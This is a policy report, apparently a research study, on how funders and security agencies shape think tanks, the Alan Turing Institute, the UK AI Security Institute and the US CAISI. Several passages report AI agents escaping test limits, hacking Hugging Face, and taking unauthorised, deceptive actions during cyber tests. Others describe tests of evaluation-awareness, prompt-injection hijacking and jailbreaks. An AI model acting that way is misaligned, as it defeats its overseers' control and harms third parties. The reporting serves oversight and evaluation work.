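The Quincy Institute was less careful when it updated its database in March 2026. Its *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) covers 75 leading foreign policy think tanks. In 2024 Pentagon contractors gave them at least $7 million, and foreign governments gave more than $25 million. Quincy suggests that this money might explain why so many of them supported the war that the United States launched against Iran on 28 February 2026. Yet three of the supporters it names,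 including the American Enterprise Institute, disclose nothing about their donors, so the database can't show that money explains their position.

### Would other funders or more disclosure help?

Defenders of the current system say that funders simply support people who already agree with them. Quincy accepts that this is possible, but it would still be perspective filtering. An UnHerd opinion piece (2025) describes a CSIS report that called for a larger US strategic arsenal. Northrop Grumman, which makes the new Sentinel nuclear missile, sponsored the launch event and had given CSIS at least $500,000 since 2019. The report's author may have held this view for years, but the company still helped him reach a wider audience.

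Another defence is that an institute with many funders need not fear any one of them. Estefanía Terán Valdez of On Think Tanks, a consultancy, gave some support for this at the Quincy panel. In her organisation's survey of 297 think tanks in 95 countries, most got no more than 30 percent of their money from a single donor, though a fifth got at least 80 percent from one. She recommended a mix of funders, but argued that the form of funding matters more than its source. An institute can spend core funding on its own priorities, but if it relies on short project grants, it has to keep looking for topics that donors like.

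Having several funders helps only if they want different things. The British Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament lists BAE Systems, Boeing, Airbus, Lockheed Martin, Leonardo and Rolls-Royce among the donors to the British think tanks in the 45-institute study. An analyst who offended one of these companies might keep the support of the other five, but a proposal for large cuts in military spending could worry all six. Donors with other interests have also become scarcer. The Wilson Center reports that the Hewlett and MacArthur foundations, two large American charities, stopped funding work on nuclear risk because they saw too little measurable progress on policy.

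The critics have funders and positions too. Quincy's start-up money came mainly from wealthy donors, including George Soros, according to Greene (2023), and its reports on military funding support its own case for a less militarised foreign policy. Pelopidas wrote *Nuclear Weapons Scholarship as a Case of Self-Censorship in Security Studies* before he studied the field's funding. His research programme refuses money from both the nuclear weapons industry and anti-nuclear campaigners, and the European Research Council paid for the work. That removes one conflict of interest, but he already had an opinion when he began the study. Quincy's position is a good reason to check its interpretations, but it matters less for its basic figures, which come from the think tanks' own donor lists.

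Disclosure is the most widely supported remedy. Michael Hartmann, a former foundation official on the Quincy panel, compared funding to evidence in court that is "relevant but not dispositive". Readers should know who funded the research but should not judge it on that alone. He added that foundations routinely ask applicants who else supports them, so it is odd that the public can't find out. In 2025 Quincy found that 18 of the 50 think tanks it studied revealed no donors. It wants Congress to require non-profits that try to influence policy to name every company and government that gives them more than $10,000.

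There are some reasonable objections to donor disclosure. Terán Valdez pointed out that naming donors can put staff at risk in some countries and that small institutes may lack the money to keep good records. Responsible Statecraft adds that some American institutes fear political retribution against their donors. Voluntary disclosure also puts institutes that publish their donors at a disadvantage, because they are the ones that appear in critical reports. The Atlantic Council topped Quincy's 2026 list of institutes receiving contractors' money, but only among those that disclose their donors. A legal requirement to disclose would remove that disadvantage.

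Even a complete donor list would not show how donations affect a think tank's research. CSIS publishes its donors online and names the funders of individual projects in its reports. But a CSIS report on American munitions stocks, which recommended measures that would raise military spending, did not mention the institute's funding from weapons companies. CSIS told Quincy that it had paid for the report from general funds, so its rules did not require a disclosure. Readers could have found the companies on its website, but not whether anyone at CSIS had considered a recommendation that the companies would have liked less and decided against it.

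## The Alan Turing Institute's move to defence work

The Alan Turing Institute is the UK's national institute for data science and AI. It is separate from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the Turing Institute in a letter to put defence and national security at the core of its work, and it agreed the following month. The institute also closed 78 research projects. Most of those closures probably came from a reorganisation that was already under way, although some reports attributed them to Kyle's letter.

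### The institute before the letter

The Alan Turing Institute became a charity in March 2015. Its members are the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funding body, University College London, and the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford and Warwick. The institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (Alan Turing Institute, 2025) gives its legal purpose as "the furtherance of education for the public benefit" in the data sciences. *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* (Claridge, 2025) reports that AI was added to its remit two years after it was founded.

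The institute already did defence work. Carter's *Alan Turing Institute Appoints New Directors to Tackle Societal Issues* lists national security as one of three "grand challenges" in the institute's strategy, alongside health and sustainability. Some of its researchers developed faster weather forecasts with the Met Office and built digital replicas of patients' hearts, while others worked in centres for defence AI, cyber defence and emerging security technology. The institute's partners included the Ministry of Defence, the ministry's research laboratory, the domestic security service MI5 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

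The defence and security partnership pays through a subsidiary, Turing Innovations Limited.

| Source of income, year to March 2025 | £ million | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EPSRC | 20.3 | 41% |
| Other research councils | 2.4 | 5% |
| Strategic and other research partners | 9.5 | 19% |
| Turing Innovations Limited | 14.4 | 29% |
| Other trading, investments and donations | 2.4 | 5% |
| Total | 49.0 | 100% |

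The accounts do not split the subsidiary's income between GCHQ, MI5 and the Ministry of Defence, and some of it may have come from other customers. The subsidiary spent £14.1 million, roughly as much as it earned, so the defence work left little money for anything else. EPSRC gave the institute £17.8 million for its core running costs. The government therefore had more power over the institute through the civilian science budget than through the agencies that would use the defence research.

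### The earlier reorganisation

The Alan Turing Institute had been trying to do fewer things since its *Turing 2.0 institute strategy* (2023). A panel of independent experts then reviewed its first five years for EPSRC. *Alan Turing Institute governance 'not fit for purpose'* (Times Higher Education, 2024) reported that the panel found clear value in the institute's work but thought its governance was holding it back. Research Live (2024) adds that the panel wanted any future core funding to depend on a new governance structure, clarity about what the new strategy would do and achieve, a business plan, and a five-year financial plan. In May 2024 EPSRC awarded the institute £100 million over five years.

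The institute reviewed more than 100 projects and decided to close, spin out or complete 78 of them. Jean Innes, the chief executive, wrote in the annual report that the choices did not reflect the quality of the research. She said the institute had learned it needed to concentrate on a few large projects, and that the change was in line with EPSRC's conditions. Money was probably a factor too. The institute spent about £9 million more than it received in each of the two years to March 2025. Much of this was planned spending from earlier grants, but the institute could not have kept it up for long.

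Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* instead presents the 78 projects as a result of Kyle's letter. This is unlikely, because Innes places the decisions in the year that ended in March 2025, more than three months before the letter. *How not to build an AI Institute*, a critical essay from May 2025, already described an institute preparing for mass redundancies, with staff "in open revolt".

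The letter may still have led the institute to cut more projects. The trustees approved the annual report in December 2025, when they had a reason to present the cuts as their own idea. The May essay also says the institute was planning to cut a quarter of its projects, far fewer than 78 out of just over 100. Some of the difference could be because the 78 include projects that finished or moved elsewhere. A list of the date and reason for each closure would settle the question, but none appears to be public.

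The programme on digital society and public policy is the clearest case of mixed causes. The institute commissioned an outside review of it during 2024–25, before Kyle's intervention, and both co-directors had left by September 2025. Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reports that the institute's leaders allegedly told staff that month that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy. When a member of the House of Lords asked about the programme's possible closure, the minister Lord Vallance referred to the advice in the 2024 review (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). The institute now describes this work as a function that responds to demand, so researchers have less room to choose a subject that no one in government has asked about.

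### Kyle's letter and the institute's reply

In a letter to the institute's chair, Douglas Gurr, Kyle asked for closer relationships with the "security, defence, and intelligence communities", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute appoints RAF officer amid defence rebrand* (2025). He wrote that "current non-defence activity would need to be reoriented" to support the new focus and strengthen the country's own AI capabilities. He suggested overhauling the leadership and said future government funding would depend on "delivery of the vision" set out in his letter.

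Staff alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding if it did not focus on defence. His letter largely supports the allegation, although it made future funding conditional and did not cancel the current grant, which runs until March 2029. In August, whistleblowers on the staff also complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They accused the leadership of misusing public funds, creating a toxic working environment and failing to deliver the charity's mission.

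In their reply, published on 15 August, Innes and Gurr said that the institute had a duty to help protect the country and would "step up" its defence work, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). They promised to continue important work on health and the environment where it could support the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders. This was a weaker commitment than before, when health and the environment were two of the institute's three grand challenges.

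On 4 September Innes announced that she was stepping down. Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) reported her saying that the reorganisation was ending and it was "the right time for new leadership". Her departure followed the minister's letter, the complaint to the regulator and months of unrest over job cuts, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Kyle moved to another department in a reshuffle the same month, but the policy remained in place.

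In October the institute announced its new programme, including a mission to protect power grids, water systems and transport from cyber-attacks. One of its tools imitates an industrial control system so that malicious software reveals what it is designed to do. The board commissioned Blythe Crawford, a retired air commodore who had run the Royal Air Force's air and space warfare centre, to advise on supporting the government's defence and intelligence plans.

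Much of the civilian work survived, and the institute had not become a defence laboratory by the end of 2025. The heart project continued, and Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025) describes work on predicting weather, oceans and sea ice, and on cutting emissions from transport and manufacturing.

### The 2026 review

Before Kyle wrote his letter, EPSRC's grant already provided for a review halfway through its term. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency that includes EPSRC, published the result in April 2026. Its *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* found "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but concluded that the institute's strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory".

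The panel recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. It also called for clearer priorities and stronger governance, and asked the institute to agree with EPSRC on how to measure value for money. It wanted the institute to involve important stakeholders more, including on its board, and to bring back external scientific advice and scrutiny. Arab48's *فشل وضعف في الأداء* (2026) reports that the institute accepted that it needed to reform faster.

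The criticisms of governance are fairly convincing, because the 2024 panel had made similar ones before Kyle became involved. The verdict on strategic alignment is harder to interpret, because an institute can fall out of alignment either by losing its direction or because ministers have changed what they want from it. By 2026 both had probably happened at the Turing. The reviewers were independent of the institute, but UKRI spends the government's money, and the mission the reviewers recommended was very close to the one ministers had been demanding. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* makes the same connection.

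The incoming chief executive, George Williamson, had run His Majesty's Government Communications Centre (HMGCC) since 2021. HMGCC develops specialist technology for national security. Before that he was a director general for technology at the Foreign Office and spent his early career in academia, according to HMGCC's *New Year Honour for our CEO George Williamson*. He is an understandable choice for an institute with a security mission because he knows what the agencies need, but he may also share their assumptions about which problems matter.

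UKRI said it would help the institute write a plan and a set of "critical success factors" by September 2026, and that an independent assessment would follow. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported on 30 November that academic reviewers had found "positive progress" and thought the institute was on the right trajectory. Their review seems to be the promised assessment. The plan does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how much money will move to defence or what the institute must achieve to count as successful.

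### Was defence the right remedy?

The government argued that whoever pays for a national institute should have a say in what it does. A spokesperson for Kyle's former department called the institute independent but "heavily reliant on public funding". Lord Vallance, in another answer on Parallel Parliament, said the institute had made progress with its reforms but still needed to move away from a broad portfolio of projects.

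Kyle also wanted the institute to do research that companies and individual universities could not or would not do. Defence research fits that description well. Few university departments can handle secret data, and the institute already works with GCHQ and MI5, an advantage that would be hard to build elsewhere. But the weather work fits too, since it depends on a long partnership with a national forecasting agency. Kyle's test is a good argument against spreading money over a hundred small projects, but it isn't a reason to put defence ahead of all the other work that meets it.

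Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, objected to using defence research as "cover for broader institutional failure", though not to defence research as such. He called a near-exclusive defence focus a "perversion" of the institute's original mission and wanted it to give the government "dispassionate advice" on the ethics and regulation of AI. Harin Sellahewa, a computing professor at the University of Buckingham, warned that a narrow focus would shut out many academics and that people might stop seeing the Turing as the national institute.

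The case for reform was strong, and two reviews supported it. But evidence of poor management does little to support making defence the institute's single purpose. That decision rests much more on the government's judgment of national need, which ministers are entitled to make. Clement-Jones's worry about advice seems the most serious objection. Other organisations can take over projects on health or the climate if someone funds them, but it is harder to replace a publicly funded body with the standing to tell ministers that they are using AI badly. An institute whose funding depends on pleasing ministers is poorly placed to do so.

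### Effects on the research so far

The effect on the institute's choice of research questions is documented, which is unusual. In his letter, Kyle named the subject he wanted and tied funding to it, and the institute changed its programme. Ministers now set its broad direction, while the board and the defence partners have more influence over individual projects. If the "key stakeholders" whom UKRI wants on the board include the defence agencies, those agencies would help govern the institute that works for them.

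There is no comparable evidence that the institute has changed a conclusion to suit the government, and no known case of an unwelcome finding that would test whether it would. The new programme is also too recent to have produced much. The best place to look for an effect on findings is probably AI for Data-Driven Advantage, a research centre that the institute set up in April 2026 to study the "responsible, resilient and effective" use of AI in defence. In a job advertisement for the centre's deputy lead, Alan Turing Institute (2026) asks for someone to mentor researchers "in line with Defence's feedback and requirements". The deputy lead should also have a record of winning grants from defence funders and help secure the centre's finances. A researcher in that position has a reason to soften a report concluding that a military AI system is irresponsible, even if nobody asks them to.

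The evidence on publication is mixed. The deputy lead will also produce "high-profile public research reports" and needs a strong record of peer-reviewed work, so the centre evidently intends to publish some of its research. In 2025 the institute completed a government commission on small language models, tested on health questions, and released the full code with two technical reports. Outside researchers can rerun that work and check the claim that a model small enough for a laptop performed almost as well as the best ones on these questions, which they couldn't do for a study that used secret data. No public document appears to set out who decides whether results from the agencies' contracts are published.

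The institute could publish the number of studies that defence and intelligence agencies commission each year, even if it had to keep some titles secret, so that readers could see how many reports are unpublished. Bringing back external scientific advice would also help, provided that some advisers have security clearances and none depend on the same agencies for money.

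## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, often before companies release them, and advises the British government on their dangers. Unlike the Alan Turing Institute, it is part of the government. It works closely with the security agencies, and an official from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ ran it for most of a year. In 2026 AISI nevertheless published findings that AI companies would probably have preferred to keep quiet. It is much harder to tell whether AISI would publish something that embarrassed British ministers.

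### Its place in government

AISI started in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and until July 2026 it was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times that of the American testing centre. Some senior staff used to work for companies whose models AISI tests. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led a team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI.

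In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government abolished the science department and moved AI policy and dealings with AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). This probably gives AISI more influence, but it also means its findings reach the public from an office close to the prime minister.

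AISI is not a regulator and cannot demand a model from a company or stop a release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on the companies' goodwill and that only new legislation could change this. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. After this incident, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister in September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

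AISI's closest security partner is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ and advises the UK on cyber-attacks. ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* reprints the government's plan for AISI to build on the NCSC's expertise and work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the wider national security community. AISI also partners with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. The research organisation AI Now criticised this partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence, where the models' vulnerabilities could threaten national security.

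These partners have information that AISI needs. Testers can measure whether a model can break into a network, but the NCSC knows much more about what real attackers do and which defences fail. The government gave the partnership a more practical task in October 2026, when it announced that AISI, the NCSC and the digital department would develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents, which are models that can use a computer and take many steps on their own (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

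AISI's core budget comes from a civilian department and no security agency is known to choose its projects, so it isn't quite an embedded institute. It depends on ministers for money and on companies for access to their models. The security agencies mainly provide knowledge and some of its leaders.

### The new name and the director from GCHQ

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who later pushed the Turing Institute towards defence, announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) told Onwurah that the name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team, which would work with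 the Home Office.

The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, on using AI to help the economy grow. It also said a revitalised AISI would increase public confidence in AI and encourage businesses to use it. The government therefore needs the tests to identify dangerous models, but it also wants people to trust AI and the companies that build it to invest. The Pentagon's missile-defence office had a similar problem in 1998, when it commissioned a review partly to give its own manager confidence in the software.

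In the autumn of 2025, Adam Beaumont, who had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, became AISI's interim director. The UK government's *Adam Beaumont* lists running an AI research laboratory and managing the response to terrorist incidents among his earlier work. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* revealed the appointment about a month after he started, and AISI confirmed it after the publication asked about it. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, read the appointment as a further step towards security and defence and away from safety.

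Beaumont left in August 2026 to return to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). His successor, Henry de Zoete, is a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who helped set up AISI. Beaumont's return raises a question about his independence, since a director who expects to go back to an agency has a reason not to annoy it. But GCHQ doesn't sell AI models, and it has good reason to want an honest account of what they can do.

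### Did the remit narrow?

The government said that AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*). Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* concluded that the institute would drop those subjects in favour of cybersecurity and crime. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was disappointed, while AISI's chair said that the focus had been on security from the start.

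If the chair is right, the statement described what AISI was already doing, and little research was lost. Staff still learned from it which subjects ministers did not want. Findings about bias could also embarrass AISI's own government, because public bodies are using AI more and a biased model could treat citizens unfairly. Nobody has shown that ministers excluded bias for this reason.

The AI Security Institute continued other research on AI's social effects. Its listed research areas include how AI could influence people's views and reduce their autonomy, and how society can become more resilient as important sectors adopt AI. In 2025 it published a study which found that chatbots can change people's political opinions. In October 2026 its homepage still featured its persuasion research, published in *Science*.

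AISI also studies alignment, which is whether AI systems behave as intended, and how people can keep control of systems that do not. By February 2026 a grant programme for alignment research had attracted £27 million from AISI and its partners and was funding 60 projects (AI Security Institute). The same month, AISI began a partnership with the company ElevenLabs on how AI voices affect security and society.

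The remit therefore narrowed much less than the new name suggested. Work on persuasion and voice cloning probably survived partly because foreign governments and fraudsters could use both, which makes them easy to describe as security risks. American oceanographers once joked about painting their projects blue to get Navy money, and AISI researchers who want to study social questions may have a similar incentive to present them as security problems. Unfair treatment of job applicants is harder to present that way, so AISI is most likely to neglect subjects of that kind.

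Counting AISI's publications by topic before and after February 2025 would be a better test, but AISI's own categories are too broad for that. Its "Organisation" category includes the alignment grants, the voice partnership, an international meeting and a review of the year.

### How an evaluation runs

AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The developers decide which models to provide, so a company could withhold some, and AISI could do little except complain.

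AISI's staff then test what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. In a cyber test, they give an agent an objective, such as breaking into a simulated corporate network, and see how far it gets. Other tests check whether a model can help with biological and chemical work, or copy itself and evade human control. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes research on whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. This matters for all the other tests, because good behaviour that appears only during testing is weak evidence of how a model will behave after release.

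The developer gets the results in time to fix problems before the model is widely available. AISI also informs British officials and allied governments. In a written statement to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the government said AISI would test models from any country and share its research with allies.

Some results then become public through AISI's own posts and technical reports. Others appear in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities AISI found. This is useful evidence that the tests have some effect, but each company writes its own card and can choose how serious to make a vulnerability sound.

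AISI's public account of its work does not explain how the institute decides what to publish. AISI has good reasons to withhold some details. A full description of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals until the model's developer fixed the weakness, and companies would be less willing to share unreleased products if AISI revealed their trade secrets. But readers can't tell whether AISI withheld a detail because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing, and the same problem arises when the Pentagon reviews research before publication.

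AISI is more open about its methods. It gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. Outside researchers can run similar tests on a model that is already on sale, but they can't repeat a test on an unreleased version, and the company may have changed the model before releasing it.

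### What AISI published in 2026

In April and May 2026 AISI reported on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. The Star reports that the models could complete it much more quickly.

AISI also found that these abilities were improving faster than it had thought. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* had estimated that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By April 2026, its estimated doubling time for cyber capabilities was four months, as Quinn reported for the news site Digit. If both figures describe the same trend, the estimated growth in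 task length over a year rose from a factor of about 2.8 (2^(12/8)) to a factor of 8 (2^(12/4)).

These results were only partly unwelcome to the AI companies. A government laboratory's finding that a model is dangerously good at hacking may bring calls for regulation, but it also confirms that the model is very capable, which may attract customers. The findings were useful to the government as well. The ministers for technology and security warned businesses about Mythos the week after Anthropic announced it, in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They cited AISI's testing and urged businesses to follow official guidance and use the NCSC's services. AISI's warnings about hacking therefore supported the work of the NCSC, its closest partner, so publishing them was not a hard test of AISI's independence.

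The report AISI published in August is better evidence. AI agents had taken unauthorised actions during AISI's own cyber tests. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* attributes most of these actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and some to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When an objective was difficult, the agents kept looking for other ways to achieve it, some of which involved deception. AISI described "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" that went further than it had expected.

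A company would find it hard to advertise a product that deceives people and exceeds its instructions. AISI named the models and, according to MLex, issued a technical report with its statement. The incident was awkward for AISI too. It admitted that its own choices in designing the test had partly enabled the behaviour, whereas a body that cared mainly about its reputation could have blamed the models alone.

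The companies were also disclosing similar incidents in the summer of 2026, so AISI's report was less shocking than it would have been a year earlier. AISI would have shown more independence if it had published such a finding while a developer was denying that its models behaved this way. Still, the report is good evidence that close ties to security agencies do not prevent a government tester from publicly criticising powerful companies.

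In another 2026 publication, AISI compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of the leading closed models. It found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Outsiders can check this work much more easily, because they can test the two open models themselves.

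In a statement carried by MLex, AISI also warned that cheap evaluations can make models look less capable than they are, which could mislead developers and officials deciding whether to release them. The argument is plausible, because models can often do more with more time and computing power. It also supports a larger budget for AISI.

### The loss of access in September 2026

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had tested both Mythos and Fable before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, and did not give it to AISI. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests.

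Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the American government had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official defended the request, saying the companies were American and the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure first.

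The evidence suggests that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the White House's request, rather than to punish AISI for having recently reported the bad behaviour of Mythos 5. AISI told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, and the request also covered OpenAI. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release. De Zoete cited this when he assured the committee that AISI could still test models that represented large advances across the industry.

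The White House reversed its request in October, 17 days after Politico's report. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* says Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the change. He announced that AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked how long the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

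The older institutes did not have this weakness. No foreign government could have cut off RAND's data, although the Air Force could have dismissed it. The US government can cut off AISI's access without its sponsor or the company being tested having much say. AISI therefore has a reason to avoid upsetting American officials as well as American companies, although it is not known to have softened a report for either.

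### What outsiders cannot see

AISI does not appear to publish a list of its evaluations. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that Narayan's October announcement named one model but not all the others under test. Readers therefore can't tell how many evaluations remain private, or whether the published ones are typical. It would help if AISI published even a yearly total of the evaluations it carries out.

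Parliament does not always get quick answers from AISI. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that his Commons committee had asked to meet AISI in July and waited until September for a response. AISI then proposed a date when members would be away. The delay may have been due to poor administration during a busy summer, when AISI was also changing its director and its place in government. But the director of the Pentagon's test office must by law report to Congress every year, and AISI appears to have no similar duty to Parliament.

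AISI has been more open about models than about its relations with governments. A journalist revealed the appointment of its director from GCHQ, and the press revealed the American request to withhold models. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

One important piece of AISI's private advice has become public. On 29 November 2026 de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, AISI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Burnham about the growing risks of AI. They thought, with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as saying that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and reports their view that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable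 systems. This criticism was far more serious for the AI companies than a list of faults in one model.

Burnham appears to have welcomed the letter. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that he asked AISI to publish it on the day he called for an international agreement on AI safety. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The government's budget had just provided another £500 million for AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services. None of this casts doubt on the letter, and its authors may well have written the same to a prime minister who did not want to hear it.

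A harder case would be a finding that a model the government had bought was unsafe, or that ministers had exaggerated how well their safety agreements worked. No such finding by AISI is publicly known. It may never have made one, or it may have reported one privately and persuaded officials to fix the problem. It is also unclear whether AISI could have published its letter if Burnham had not asked it to.

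## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the security agencies

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does much the same work as AISI with far less money. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Its sponsor is therefore civilian, but military and intelligence agencies have helped with its tests since 2024. In June 2026 President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, the power to decide which AI models are good enough at hacking to need special handling. Within days, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

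### Three names

The office began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the Trump administration planned to keep the word "safety" in the name and leave the responsibilities largely unchanged. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in an announcement MeriTalk dates to 3 June. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

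Lutnick told CAISI to test models, under voluntary agreements with developers, for "demonstrable risks" such as help with cyber-attacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, work with the intelligence agencies on test methods, and resist foreign regulation that might burden American technology. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's focus areas, including spreading AI through the American economy and encouraging other countries to adopt American AI. These duties give CAISI a reason to prefer favourable results for American models.

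CAISI took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the autumn of 2026, after Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), its general page on AI, has used the new term since at least 30 September. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 remit almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". It still gives the centre the lead only on *unclassified* evaluations of national security risks.

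### TRAINS and classified testing

The formal link with the security agencies dates from the Biden administration. In November 2024 the institute set up the TRAINS taskforce, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security, and became its chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's AI office
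- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

The members lend specialists and equipment, help design tests, and join in risk assessments and simulated attacks on models. CAISI could not easily do without them, because an AI researcher can't tell whether a model's advice about a nuclear weapon is correct, and most of the people who can tell work in secret programmes. The agencies also use CAISI's work. According to NIST's presentation, one aim of TRAINS is to give findings to national security bodies "for use in their mission space".

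In May 2026 CAISI, which already had relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how the tests work. Companies provide models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards might hide. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified environments, where testers can use secret information.

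CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. It has published only a small share of these, and most of the rest probably concern American models. As with AISI, readers can't tell whether the published evaluations are typical.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's best-known publication, released on 30 September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

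Two of the tests concerned security. In a hijacking test, the tester hides a malicious instruction in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to see whether the agent abandons its user's task. In a jailbreaking test, the tester words a harmful request to try to get past the model's safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results.

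| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Software engineering and hacking tasks | The best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One American model cost 35 percent less than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks |
| Hijacking | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as American frontier models |
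| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, and American models 8 percent |
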